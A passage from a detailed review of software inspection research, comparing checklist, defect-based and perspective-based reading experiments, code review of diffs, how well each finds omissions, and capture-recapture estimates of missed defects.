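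Hayes's cruise control explanation does not fit the published scores well. If knowing the product made the procedures more useful, the Americans should have gained more on the cruise control document than on the water-level document. The students gained about 16 points on the cruise control document and 15 on the water-level document, while the professionals gained about 12 and 23. At Strathclyde, in Scotland, the only significant advantage was on the cruise control document, where Hayes's explanation would predict the smallest advantage.

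Knowledge of the notation is a more plausible explanation, because a reader who struggles with the tables will struggle to list events from them. It is less convincing in light of the Lucent results, where the professionals found fewer defects than the students but gained about as much from the procedures. Porter and Votta note that formal notations were not standard practice in industry, although some groups at AT&T were experimenting with them. Skill with the notation may therefore affect how many defects people find without changing which technique works best.

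Training and language could also matter. In *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio attributed difficulties in using the original experimenters' materials to different cultures and skills. A procedure may need more teaching than a checklist, and Italian students may find instructions in English harder to follow than American students do. Language cannot be the whole explanation, because the result at Strathclyde, in an English-speaking country, was mixed. None of the published comparisons separates training from the other differences between the sites.

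Another possibility is that readers ran out of time, because they had to make their lists before they could find any defects. In the original experiment, the limit was two hours for every technique. The students' scores were lower on the longer document, as one would expect if time was short, but the professionals' scores did not differ significantly between the two documents. At Strathclyde, defect-based readers had their advantage on the longer document, where a shortage of time should have hurt them most. Giving some readers three or four hours would test this better.

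The Linköping researchers also added defects to the list of known ones, which affects every detection rate and can shrink a procedure's advantage. For example, if defect-based teams find 24 of 42 defects and checklist teams find 18, the gap is 14 percentage points. If the list grows to 60 and both groups find 5 of the 18 additions, the rates become 48 and 38 percent, and the gap falls to 10 points. The additions also mean that the original experimenters had overlooked defects in documents they had studied closely.

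Porter and Votta suspected that people would have to write new procedures for each environment. That may be true for the shop, whose refund rules are very different from the requirements for a cruise control. But it does not explain the European results, because the European researchers used the same documents that Porter and colleagues had written the procedures for.

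## Experiments with reading from the user's, designer's and tester's perspectives

In perspective-based reading, each inspector takes the role of someone who will later work from the document. One inspector reads a requirements document as a tester, another as a designer and a third as a user of the finished system. Each produces something needed in that role, such as test cases, a design sketch or a description of how people will use the system. In several experiments, people reading this way found more defects than ad hoc readers. In a pair of Brazilian experiments, most of the improvement over a checklist came from finding more omissions. There is much less evidence that inspectors using different perspectives find different defects, which was the original reason for combining the three perspectives.

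### How building something exposes an omission

Someone who only reads a requirement can miss what it leaves out, but someone who has to build something from it gets stuck when the document lacks a fact they need.

Basili and colleagues gave the tester five questions to answer while writing tests for each requirement:

1. Is there enough information to identify what to test and to choose the test criteria?
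2. Would another requirement lead to a similar test with a contradictory result?
3. Will the test give the correct value in the correct units?
4. Could a programmer interpret the requirement differently, and would that affect the test?
5. Does the requirement make sense, given the general description and what the reader knows about the application?

Only the first question is directly about missing information. The others deal mainly with contradictions, wrong facts and ambiguity, although a reader can come across an omission while answering any of them.

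In the same experiment, the designer drew up a high-level design and the user wrote a user's manual. In later experiments, the user wrote use cases, step-by-step accounts of how someone uses the system. The table shows how the three perspectives apply to the shop's request to let support staff refund a paid order, in full or in part.

| Perspective | What the reader builds | Where the reader gets stuck | Omission |
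|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Tests that refund 30 euros of an 80-euro order, then 50, then 1 more | The request gives no expected result for the last refund | Limit on the total |
| Designer | A diagram of the messages between the shop and the payment provider | The request does not say what to do if no reply arrives | Silent provider |
| User | A use case in which an employee opens the order, enters 30 euros and confirms | The use case works on paper, but the agent's code has no place to enter an amount | Partial refunds |

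Partial refunds are missing only from the code, so a reviewer has to take the extra step of trying the use case against the code to discover the omission.

In practice, the perspectives do not divide the omissions this neatly. A tester might also think of a provider that does not answer, and a designer might draw only the messages for a successful refund. A designer who reaches the case where the provider does not answer may decide, while drawing the diagram, that the program should try three times, then add that and carry on. Designers make such decisions all the time, so this one may not feel like a defect in the document. The technique works only if readers notice when they are adding something the document should have specified.

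### The experiment at NASA

Basili and colleagues tested the technique on professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Twelve took part in a pilot in November 1994 and fourteen others in the main run in June 1995. They read two kinds of document:

- Generic documents described a cash machine (17 pages, 29 seeded defects) and a parking garage (16 pages, 27 seeded defects). One requirement, for example, was that the bank's computer should check whether the bank had issued the card.
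- NASA documents were two specifications for flight dynamics software, each with 15 seeded defects. One requirement consisted of formulas for correcting the times of a spacecraft's sensor readings. These documents were 27 pages long in the pilot, and the researchers shortened them for the main run.

On the first day, each developer read one document of each kind using NASA's usual technique. Two days later, the researchers taught each developer one perspective, and the developer used it to read the other two documents. Half the developers read the two pairs of documents in the opposite order, so that every document had readers using each technique. Nobody used perspective-based reading first, in case it influenced how they applied their usual technique. The people who marked the results did not know which technique a reader had used.

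The researchers also simulated teams by combining the lists of three people who had read alone. A perspective-based team had one reader from each perspective, while a team using the usual technique could have any three readers. The table gives the average for all possible teams.

| Average detection rate | Individuals, usual technique | Individuals, perspective-based | Teams, usual technique | Teams, perspective-based |
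|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, generic | 21 percent | 25 percent | 44 percent | 53 percent |
| Pilot, NASA | 14 percent | 13 percent | 30 percent | 31 percent |
| Main run, generic | 25 percent | 32 percent | 48 percent | 62 percent |
| Main run, NASA | 47 percent | 51 percent | 79 percent | 85 percent |

For individuals, only the gain on the generic documents in the main run was statistically significant (p = 0.002), while for teams both gains in the main run were significant. The researchers could not use an ordinary significance test for teams because each person belonged to many simulated teams. They swapped people between the two groups in every possible way and recalculated the advantage each time. For the generic documents in the main run, the real grouping gave the second-largest advantage of 3,003 groupings (p = 0.0007). For the NASA documents, it ranked 67th of 1,716 (p = 0.039).

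The largest change in the table is between the pilot and the main run. Individuals using the usual technique found 14 percent of the defects in the NASA documents in the pilot and 47 percent in the main run, an increase several times larger than any gain from perspective-based reading. Between the runs, the researchers shortened these documents, added a practice document of the same kind and had readers work in a classroom instead of their offices. Different people also took part in each run, so the increase cannot be attributed to any one of these changes.

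### Why the gain was larger on generic documents

Basili and colleagues thought that familiarity with the NASA documents had weakened the effect. Several developers said they were tempted to return to their usual technique when reading these documents. The more experienced developers seemed more likely to do this, and one wrote, "I reverted to what I normally do." Years of experience in the assigned role were only weakly related to how many defects a perspective-based reader found.

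The order of the documents is another possible explanation. On the first day, everyone read a NASA document first and a generic one second. On the second day, when they read from a perspective, they read the generic document first. If people tire during the day, this order favoured the new technique on the generic documents and worked against it on the NASA documents, as Basili and colleagues acknowledged.

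The Shape of Code (2015), a blog on software engineering data, published a re-analysis of the original results. Its statistical model accounted for each person having read several documents. Detection rates depended on the kind of document and on whether people read it first or second that day, but perspective-based reading made no noticeable difference.

Perspective-based reading may still have an effect. In the main run, individuals gained 7.5 percentage points on the generic documents and 4 on the NASA documents. A gain of about 6 points from the technique and 2 from reading a document first would produce those figures. But the 6 points would include anything people had learned from the first day's reading, because no group used the usual technique on both days.

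### Replications with students

In *Empirical investigation of perspective-based reading* (1997), Ciolkowski, Differding and colleagues repeated the experiment in Kaiserslautern, Germany, in two runs with 25 and 26 students, who read the two generic documents. Both individuals and teams found significantly more defects with perspective-based reading than with ad hoc reading. The researchers also held real team meetings and found no significant difference between real and simulated teams, which supports the use of simulated teams at NASA.

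Regnell and colleagues summarise two more experiments with these documents. At Maryland in 1998, Forrest Shull found that 66 students detected more defects with perspective-based reading than with ad hoc reading, but fewer per hour. Students with low or medium experience improved significantly, while the most experienced did not. At Trondheim in 1997, Sivert Sørumgård tested the original instructions against a more detailed version with 48 students. Those with the detailed instructions spent longer reading and did not find significantly more defects, so teams that adopt the technique have little reason to lengthen its procedures.

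Two Brazilian replications compared perspective-based reading with a checklist. *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project* (Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues, 2004) reports results for 18 undergraduates at the University of São Paulo and 18 at the Federal University of São Carlos. Each student read one of two generic documents with the checklist and later read the other from one of the perspectives. The researchers used longer lists of known defects than the original experimenters had, with 37 defects for the cash machine and 32 for the parking garage.

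| Average individual detection rate | Checklist | Perspective-based |
|---|---|---|
| São Paulo, cash machine | 7 percent | 11 percent |
| São Paulo, parking garage | 16 percent | 15 percent |
| São Carlos, cash machine | 10 percent | 13 percent |
| São Carlos, parking garage | 14 percent | 16 percent |

Across both universities, the average detection rate rose from 11.7 to 13.8 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The simulated teams did not differ significantly either. However, students found more defects per hour when reading from a perspective, 3.9 compared with 3.0, and this difference was significant in the combined data. Detection rates may have been low because the students were inexperienced and were Portuguese speakers reading documents in English, but the longer defect lists also lowered the rates.

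The result was clearer in *PBR vs. checklist* (He and Carver, 2006), which tested the techniques in "N-fold" inspections, where several teams inspect the same document independently. Perspective-based reading was significantly more effective than the checklist. In meetings, the checklist teams found more new defects and discarded more false ones than the perspective-based teams did.

### Results for omissions

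Basili and colleagues did not report how many omissions people found. They suggested that a team expecting many omissions could add readers using the perspective that best exposed them, and gave the user's perspective as a hypothetical example. Ciolkowski and colleagues compared classes of defect but obtained few significant results. According to Regnell and colleagues' summary of that experiment, detection rates for five defect classes did not differ significantly between the perspectives.

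Fabbri and colleagues published enough detail to compare omissions with other defects. In the next table, a "report" means one student finding one known defect. The two documents contained 26 omissions, and 18 students read each document with each technique, so each technique could have produced up to 468 reports of omissions.

| Class of defect | Possible reports | Checklist | Perspective-based |
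|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 468 | 34 (7 percent) | 57 (12 percent) |
| Ambiguous information | 216 | 19 (9 percent) | 32 (15 percent) |
| Inconsistent information | 252 | 39 (15 percent) | 26 (10 percent) |
| Incorrect fact | 180 | 45 (25 percent) | 52 (29 percent) |
| Extraneous or other | 126 | 6 (5 percent) | 3 (2 percent) |
| All | 1,242 | 143 (12 percent) | 170 (14 percent) |

Perspective-based readers made 27 more reports than checklist readers, and 23 of these were omissions. Omission reports rose from 11 to 17 for the cash machine document and from 23 to 40 for the parking garage document, as one would expect if building something forces readers to look for missing information. Contradictions between two sentences became harder to find, perhaps because a reader working on one requirement at a time is less likely to remember a conflicting one elsewhere.

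Omissions were also harder to find than other defects. Checklist readers found 7 percent of the omissions and 14 percent of the other defects. Basili and Selby found no such gap in programs, where most readers and testers had a specification to work from.

Students reported omissions more often with perspective-based reading than with the checklist, but as a group they found 15 of the 26 different omissions with either technique. Perspective-based reading made any one student more likely to notice an omission, which matters to a team of three. Some of the increase in reports could also come from practice, because every student used the checklist first. Fabbri and colleagues did not test whether the combined increase was statistically significant.

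The three perspectives were about equally good at finding omissions. Designers made 20 of the 57 reports, testers 19 and users 18. These figures give a team no reason to add user-perspective readers to catch omissions.

### Whether the perspectives find different defects

The case for using three perspectives depends on readers from each one finding defects that the others miss, so that they duplicate less work and the team covers more of the document. Basili and colleagues measured the overlap in the main run by counting the defects that were found from all three perspectives. These made up 5 of the 23 defects found in the cash machine document and 8 of the 15 found in one NASA document. The researchers concluded that the perspectives overlapped much more on NASA documents and suggested tailoring the procedures to those documents.

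However, overlap also depends on how many defects each person finds. Two people who each find half the defects will share more of them than two who each find a quarter, even if they all read in the same way. Each perspective had about two readers per document. Suppose that the perspectives made no difference and that each reader found defects independently at the average rate, 32 percent for generic documents and 51 percent for NASA documents. All three perspectives would then share about 5 of the 29 cash machine defects and about 7 of the 15 NASA defects. The actual figures were 5 and 8, so there is no sign that the perspectives differed more on the generic documents.

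The same problem affects the Brazilian results. Fabbri and colleagues described the perspectives as complementary, partly because only 2 of the 21 cash machine defects found at São Paulo were found by readers from all three. But when each student finds about 11 percent of the defects, three small groups will find few of the same ones whatever instructions they follow.

Regnell and colleagues tested the claim directly in a 1998 experiment with thirty fourth-year students at Lund University. Each student read one of two generic documents, for a cash machine or a parking garage, from one perspective, with five students for each combination. Users wrote use cases, testers grouped the possible inputs as in functional testing, and designers used structured analysis, a way of modelling a system before building it. Designers found 28 percent of the defects on average, users 25 percent and testers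 23 percent. These differences were not significant, nor were the differences in which defects students found from each perspective (p = 0.65 for the cash machine and 0.91 for the parking garage). Students found 24 defects in each document, and 10 of those were found by students from all three perspectives.

Regnell and colleagues also simulated inspections to see how large a difference their test could detect. They assumed that each perspective was better at finding its own third of the defects. The test reliably detected a gap of more than 30 percentage points between the detection rates for a perspective's own defects and for the rest, or more than 20 points when detection rates were low. A 30-point gap is large for students who find a quarter of the defects on average, because it would mean finding 45 percent of their own third and 15 percent of the rest. The experiment could therefore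 have missed a moderate difference, although Regnell and colleagues described the differences it could detect as relatively small.

The published data allow a more practical comparison, between teams with one reader from each perspective and teams with three readers from the same perspective:

| Average number of defects found by three readers | Three different perspectives | One perspective |
|---|---|---|
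| Parking garage, 30 defects | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Cash machine, 29 defects | 15.4 | 15.0 |

Mixing perspectives made almost no difference. The cash machine figures leave out the student who found the most defects in the experiment, 13. The published table of who found which defect lists none of those 13, so Regnell and colleagues' comparison for the cash machine document appears to leave them out too. The parking garage figures do not have this problem.

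He and Carver provide the best evidence that the perspectives differ. Their perspective-based teams found more defects than the checklist teams, but with less overlap between team members. Finding more defects would normally increase overlap, so this result is harder to attribute to chance than the low overlap in Brazil. But because the comparison was with a checklist, it does not show whether three testers would have overlapped more than a tester, a designer and a user.

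### Other explanations for the gains

Perspective-based reading could help even if all the perspectives found the same defects, because a reader who has to write tests or draw a design must study each requirement closely, while one with a checklist can skim. The gains for individuals support this explanation, since a person reading alone cannot benefit from a colleague's different perspective. Basili and colleagues had expected the benefit to appear in teams, and called the individual gain on generic documents unexpected.

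The individual gain may also account for most of the team gain, because when readers improve, their team finds more defects even if they all read in the same way. If three readers find defects independently and each reader's detection rate rises from 25 to 32 percent, as it did on the generic documents in the main run, the team's rate should rise by about 12 points. The simulated teams gained 14 points. The calculation is only approximate, because real readers tend to find the same easy defects, but it suggests that differences between perspectives explain little of the team gain.

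Training and practice could account for some of the individual gain, because everyone at NASA and in Brazil used perspective-based reading last, after further training and practice on another document. In Shull's study at Maryland, the less experienced students gained significantly and the most experienced did not, so the procedure may mainly teach novices what experienced inspectors already do. The Trondheim result is evidence that more guidance is not always better.

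The advantage may also depend on how weak the other technique is. *What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009) combined the available experiments on team performance. Teams inspecting requirements did better with perspective-based reading than with ad hoc reading, but worse than with checklists. Ciolkowski concluded that the technique had no clear positive effect and reported "strong indicators of researcher bias", meaning signs that the experimenters' expectations had influenced the results. Lech Madeyski and Barbara Kitchenham later corrected and re-analysed the figures, according to R Documentation's *Ciolkowski09ESEM.MetaAnalysis.PBRvsCBRorAR*, which describes a data set of 21 entries from these experiments.

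Ciolkowski's result is hard to reconcile with the individual experiments described here. Perspective-based reading did better than a checklist in He and Carver's experiment, and slightly but not significantly better in Brazil. His result also implies that checklists are better than ad hoc reading, but checklists had no advantage in the experiments on defect-based reading. The results may differ partly because experimenters use these labels differently. Regnell and colleagues describe NASA's usual technique as ad hoc, but it relied on a list of typical concerns that the developers had built up over time, so it was closer to a checklist.

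An experiment could separate these explanations by giving four groups the same documents, practice and time. One group would use a good checklist, one would consist entirely of testers, one would mix the three perspectives, and one would write tests without the accompanying questions. If the testers did better than the checklist group, that would support active reading. If the mixed group did better than the testers, that would support combining perspectives, provided that designers and users working alone did no better than testers. The Lund data come closest to the second comparison, and they show almost no benefit from mixing.

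## Experiments on reading designs and code

Inspectors usually have nothing to compare a requirements document with, but they can compare a design with the requirements and code with a specification. An omission in a design or in code can therefore show up as a mismatch between two documents. In two experiments with working developers, people who read designs or C code from different perspectives found more defects than people who used a checklist. In two experiments with students, those who used a checklist did better. Few of these experiments report results for omissions separately, and those results are too limited to favour any procedure for finding missing code.

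### Starting from the higher-level document

In *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection* (1999), Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues tested perspective-based reading on designs in the Unified Modelling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for describing software. The designs contained class diagrams, which show the kinds of object in a program and their data, and collaboration diagrams, which show the messages objects exchange during an operation. Readers also had analysis documents describing what the system had to do, and they treated these documents as correct.

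Each reader followed one of three procedures:

- The designer takes each class in the analysis, finds it in the design, compares the two and marks the class with a pen. Any class that remains unmarked is missing from the design. The designer then checks that the design has a message for each operation in the analysis.
- The tester chooses inputs that should produce every result described in the analysis, then traces them through the design.
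- The implementer checks that the design contains everything a programmer would need, such as a type for each parameter and a method to receive each message.

The designer's procedure reveals omissions because the reader starts from the analysis. Suppose the online shop's analysis lists an order and an amount as the inputs to a refund, but the design has only the message `refund(order)`. A reader who looks in the design for each input from the analysis will find that the amount is missing, while one who starts from the design can match the order to the analysis and see nothing wrong.

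One of the checklist's 18 questions asked whether the design supplied all the input parameters. A checklist reader could therefore also find the missing amount, but had no step-by-step method for doing so.

### Two design experiments with opposite results

Laitenberger and colleagues studied 18 practitioners, mostly programmers, who were taking a course in object-oriented development. None had taken part in an inspection before. They read designs for a web quiz, which had 21 defects, and for a shop's sales system, which had 19. Everyone used both techniques, half starting with the checklist, and then met in teams of three.

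Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues, in *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*, ran a similar experiment with 59 third-year students at Osaka University in 2001. Each student used one technique to inspect the design of either a seminar booking system or a hospital system. Each design had 15 seeded defects.

| Average result | Checklist | Perspective-based |
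|---|---|---|
| Practitioners: share of defects found by a team | 43 percent | 58 percent |
| Practitioners: working time per defect, including meetings | 132 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Students: published individual detection rate | 70 percent | 69 percent |
| Students: time spent reading | 63 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Students: time per defect | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |

The practitioners' result is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it comes from only six teams.

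The students' nearly equal detection rates are misleading. At 10 minutes per defect, a perspective-based reader who spent 51 minutes found about 5 defects, while a checklist reader found about 10, so the two rates must have different denominators. Checklist readers inspected every diagram, but perspective-based readers saw only the diagrams assigned to their perspective, and their published rate appears to count only the defects in those diagrams. One published figure for perspective-based readers, 77.8 percent, equals 7 defects out of 9 but does not match any whole number out of 15.

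This division of the diagrams can also explain why the checklist did better in teams. Only the user read the activity diagrams, which show the steps of a process, and only the implementer read the component diagrams, which show the program's main parts. These diagrams contained 7 of the 15 defects. If each reader independently has a 70 percent chance of finding a defect in a diagram they read, a team of three has a 97 percent chance of finding it when all three read the diagram, but only a 70 percent chance when one does. When Sabaliauskaite and colleagues simulated teams of three, the checklist teams did better in at least 98 percent of the comparisons for both systems.

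In Laitenberger and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, all three procedures covered both the class diagrams and the collaboration diagrams, so the perspectives changed how people read the design without reducing how many people read each part. The Osaka result is therefore better evidence against dividing the documents among readers than against reading from a perspective.

The Osaka students were also unusually well prepared. A week before the inspection, they had drawn their own sequence and component diagrams for the same system from its requirements. (Sequence diagrams show messages in the order objects send them.) Perspective-based reading is supposed to help because it makes readers build something, and here the checklist readers had already done so. That may partly explain why a single student with a checklist found 70 percent of the defects, while a team of three practitioners found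 43 percent. The Osaka defects may also have been easier to find.

### C code at Bosch Telecom

The largest of these experiments with professionals took place at Bosch Telecom in Germany in 1998. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) describes three runs with 20 developers each. The developers read modules of the company's own C code, between 375 and 915 lines long, with 8 to 16 known defects. A developer who had written the code or another experienced developer had seeded defects typical of those found in testing. Readers also had a specification, which the researchers considered free of defects.

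The reading method used two perspectives. The code analyst wrote a description of what each function did, using a form of stepwise abstraction, and compared it with the specification. The tester devised test cases, worked through the code by hand and compared the results with the specification. The developers worked in pairs, and each read one module with this method and another with a checklist of 27 questions.

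Pairs found more defects with perspective-based reading in all three runs. The published statistics imply gains of about 13, 9 and 15 percentage points, with p-values of 0.007, 0.10 and 0.02. The paper gives a combined p-value of 0.000016, but its formula with the correct six degrees of freedom gives about 0.001, which is still strong evidence of an overall difference.

The cause of the difference is less clear. The checklist's questions were grouped under data usage, computation, comparison, control flow, interface and memory, and covered typical mistakes in C, such as using a variable before giving it a value. None of these headings directs the reader to the specification, whereas both perspectives require a comparison with it. The gain might therefore come from using the specification more thoroughly. If so, a checklist that took readers through the specification line by line could do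 as well.

When asked which technique was easiest to use, 57 percent of the developers chose the checklist, 22 percent chose their everyday way of reading and 18 percent chose the new technique, perspective-based reading. A team that lets its reviewers choose may therefore end up with a less effective technique.

### Object-oriented code

Alastair Dunsmore, Marc Roper and Murray Wood ran three experiments with third-year students at the University of Strathclyde to find out how to inspect object-oriented programs, in which the code for one task is often spread over several classes. They called this delocalisation. In their article on the last experiment, *Practical Code Inspection Techniques for Object-Oriented Systems*, they argue that reading techniques must deal with it specifically.

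Delocalisation makes it harder to be sure that something is missing. If the refund function does not limit the total, the class that handles payments might still do so. A reader can recognise a wrong calculation from the line that contains it, but has to search everywhere a check could be before reporting it missing.

In the first experiment, 47 students read Java code without instructions. Delocalised defects were concentrated among the hardest to find. In the next, 64 students tried an abstraction-driven technique, in which the reader writes a short specification for each method and follows every reference to another class. They did not find significantly more defects than with ad hoc reading. However, the abstraction-driven readers together found every defect, including some that no ad hoc reader found.

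The third experiment compared three techniques on an airline booking system. Dunsmore (2002), in *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code*, gives the full procedures:

- The checklist had 18 questions, based on 46 defects from the first two experiments. Some ask directly about absence, such as whether a class overrides an inherited method that needs to behave differently. The last question about each method is whether it matches the specification.
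- The abstraction-driven technique was a slightly simpler version of the earlier one.
- The use-case technique started from a description of how someone uses the system. The reader derived several scenarios from it, predicted the outcome of each, traced it through a sequence diagram and the code, and compared the actual outcome with the prediction.

One of Dunsmore's use cases resembles the shop's refund. A customer cancels a flight booking and gets half the price back if the flight leaves tomorrow or later. The reader derives three scenarios: the cancellation succeeds, the system has no such booking, or the flight leaves today or has already left. Code that doesn't check the date would give the wrong outcome in the third scenario. But the reader thinks of that scenario because the use case states the condition on the date.

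Dunsmore points out two weaknesses of this technique. Inspectors may not read parts of a class that play no role in the use case. Also, the sequence diagram should not be based on the code under inspection, because the diagram could then contain the same defects. A diagram made from the refund code, for example, would leave out partial refunds just as the code does.

| Third experiment, 23 students per technique | Checklist | Abstraction-driven | Use-case |
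|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of defects found, out of 14 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Average number of false reports | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Average time | 72 minutes | 77 minutes | 82 minutes |

The differences in defects found were not significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.09). The checklist may also have had an advantage, because the researchers built it from defects in their own earlier experiments and then seeded the new defects themselves. The Bosch checklist was a general one for C. A checklist based on a team's own past defects may work much better than one from a textbook, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show this.

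The third Strathclyde experiment had no ad hoc group, so its result does not show that a checklist is better than no instructions. Les Hatton's data from 308 inspections showed no benefit from checklists. However, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues cite a comparison of published inspection data, including ten data sets for code, in which checklists did better than both ad hoc and perspective-based reading.

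Usage-based reading, a relative of the use-case technique, has readers work through use cases in order of their importance to users. In *A replicated experiment of usage-based and checklist-based reading* (Thelin, Andersson and colleagues, 2004), readers using it were better than checklist readers at finding the faults most critical to users, which confirmed the result of an earlier experiment. The technique should help readers find an omission such as partial refunds, if the shop ranks them highly. It helps less with a rare failure that no use case mentions. Because the result is for critical faults, it doesn't show that usage-based reading is better at finding omissions.

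### Reading a diff

Most code review today has little in common with a Fagan inspection. The reviewer usually works alone and decides how to read the diff. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) describes how expert reviewers read real changes, based on observation and follow-up interviews. The experts read opportunistically, choosing what to look at next as their understanding developed, so a fixed reading procedure would be a considerable change for them.

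*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) summarises an experiment by Spadini and colleagues on reading order. Some reviewers read the tests before the production code (the code that users run), and others read them afterwards. Those who started with the tests found more defects in the tests and the same proportion of defects in the production code.

A reviewer could use tests as a list of what the code should do. If a diff contains a test for a 30-euro refund, the reviewer will expect the code to accept an amount. But if the author left partial refunds out of both the code and the tests, the reviewer still needs the original request to know that a test is missing.

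According to *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), Gonçalves and colleagues tested in 2022 whether explicit review strategies could reduce reviewers' cognitive load, the mental effort that a task demands. Reducing that effort does not necessarily help reviewers find more missing code. A strategy could reduce effort by narrowing the reviewer's attention to the lines in the diff, which would make some omissions harder to find.

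Memory may matter more for omissions that involve several files. The 2021 literature review also describes an experiment in which reviewers with greater working memory capacity were better at finding delocalised defects, and reviewers performed worse on larger and more complex changes. A reviewer who suspects that the refund limit is missing has to remember this while checking the payment code, some of which may not appear in the diff.

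*Does Order Matter?* (2026), a study of file order in code review, cites eye-tracking and brain-imaging research in which developers often relied on familiar patterns or recent experience to judge unfamiliar code. This could help a reviewer who has just read five payment functions that write to an audit log notice that a sixth does not, but it could mislead the reviewer if all the functions lack the same check.

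Another reviewer's comment does not seem to have a similar effect. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes a controlled experiment in which some participants saw a comment that identified a bug. The comment did not lead them to concentrate on similar defects and overlook others. A comment about one missing check may therefore not prompt the next reviewer to look for more.

### What the experiments measured for omissions

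Sabaliauskaite and colleagues repeated their comparison of simulated teams after excluding defects classed as omissions or extraneous information. The table shows how often the checklist teams had a statistically significant advantage over the perspective-based teams, which never had one.

| Design | All defects | Without omissions and extraneous information |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar system | 14 percent of comparisons | 12 percent |
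| Hospital system | 71 percent of comparisons | 0.8 percent |

For the hospital system, most of the significant results disappeared when the researchers removed both omissions and defects of extraneous information. Checklist readers may have been particularly good at finding omissions there, but the difference could also come from the extraneous information. Some of the removed defects may also have been in diagrams that only one member of each perspective-based team read. With fewer defects left, any real difference was also harder to detect.

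At Strathclyde, three of the 14 defects in the third experiment involved some form of omission, and the researchers noted that these appeared difficult to find. Their charts list the defects from easiest to hardest for readers using each technique, which gives the omissions the following ranks:

| Omission | Checklist | Abstraction-driven | Use-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect 6 | 12th | 13th | 7th |
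| Defect 13 | 11th | 9th | 12th |
| Defect 14 | 10th | 11th | 10th |

With one exception, the omissions ranked in the harder half of the defects for every technique. This differs from Basili and Selby's experiment, in which code readers found omissions about as often as commissions, although three defects are too few to overturn that result. Use-case readers found defect 6 more easily than most other defects, perhaps because one of their scenarios led to it. But the table gives only ranks, and use-case readers found the fewest defects overall, so it does not show that their technique is the best for omissions.

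In the Bosch experiment, Laitenberger and colleagues saw no pattern in the types of defect that perspective-based readers failed to find. But only three defects across the six modules were missed by all of these readers, which is too few to reveal one.

The clearest measured effect on omissions in code still comes from Basili and Selby, whose code readers found more of them than structural testers did. That result supports reading code against a specification, but it does not show which reading procedure is better, because the experiment compared reading with testing. The Bosch result supports perspective-based reading for defects in general. For omissions, the designer's method of marking off each item in the higher-level document has the best rationale, but Laitenberger and colleagues tested it only together with two other procedures, and only on designs.

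## Estimating what independent inspectors have all missed

In a parallel inspection, several people or teams inspect the same material separately and then pool their lists of defects. The overlap between the lists gives an estimate of how many defects everyone missed. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from wildlife biology, where researchers use it to estimate animal populations. It works if all the defects are about equally easy to find. If omissions are harder to find than other defects, the estimate is too low, and most of the defects it leaves out are omissions.

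### Several teams, one document

In *N-Fold Inspection* (1990), Martin and Tsai proposed that N independent teams inspect the same requirements document and that a single moderator combine their lists and remove duplicates. After a pilot study, they judged the method cost-effective for finding requirements defects and possibly suitable for mission-critical software. In *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (1992), Schneider, Tsai and Martin gave nine teams a document with a known number of seeded defects. Lulu He and Jeffrey Carver later used the same arrangement to compare reading techniques.

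The benefit of adding teams depends on how much they duplicate each other's work. If every team has the same chance *p* of finding each defect and works independently, N teams together find a share 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup> of the defects. If *p* is 30 percent, three teams would find 66 percent of the defects and nine would find 96 percent, at nine times the cost of one.

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) tested whether adding reviewers and teams is worthwhile on a live project. Over 18 months, developers at Lucent Technologies carried out 88 code inspections while writing a compiler for telephone switching software. For each piece of code, which averaged about 300 lines, the researchers randomly assigned one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers. They also picked the reviewers at random, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced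 developers.

| Comparison | Defects found per thousand lines |
|---|---|
| One team of two, against one reviewer | The team of two found more |
| One team of four, against one team of two | No significant difference |
| Two separate reviewers, against one team of two | No significant difference |
| Two teams of two, against one team of four | No significant difference |
| Two teams of two, against one team of two | No significant difference |

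In some inspections with two teams, the author had to correct the defects the first team found before the second team met. With two-person teams, this doubled the typical wait from 10 working days to 20, so the researchers stopped requiring it.

These results are puzzling because the reviewers rarely duplicated each other's work. The median overlap between their individual lists was zero, and two teams inspecting the same code found almost no defects in common. Four reviewers should therefore have found more than two. Porter and colleagues suggested that larger teams dismissed more of the reported issues in their meetings, perhaps including some real defects. Chance could also have hidden a moderate benefit from the extra reviewers. The median inspection found 12 defects per thousand lines, or fewer than four in a typical piece of code, and only 13 inspections used a single team of four.

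In a follow-up, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues found that differences between reviewers, authors and pieces of code explained much more of the variation in defects found than the number of people or teams did. They concluded that better ways of detecting defects would help more than rearranging the teams.

### The estimate from two lists

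Biologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population. In an inspection, one inspector's list of defects serves as the first catch and another's as the second.

Suppose that a document has *N* defects. Ana finds each one with probability *p*<sub>1</sub>, and Ben finds each one with probability *p*<sub>2</sub>. On average, Ana finds *n*<sub>1</sub> = *Np*<sub>1</sub> defects, Ben finds *n*<sub>2</sub> = *Np*<sub>2</sub>, and both find the same *m* = *Np*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>. Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, combine these to get

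*n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> / *m* = (*Np*<sub>1</sub> × *Np*<sub>2</sub>) / (*Np*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>) = *N*.

The probabilities cancel, so nobody needs to know how good Ana and Ben are. Biologists call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate.

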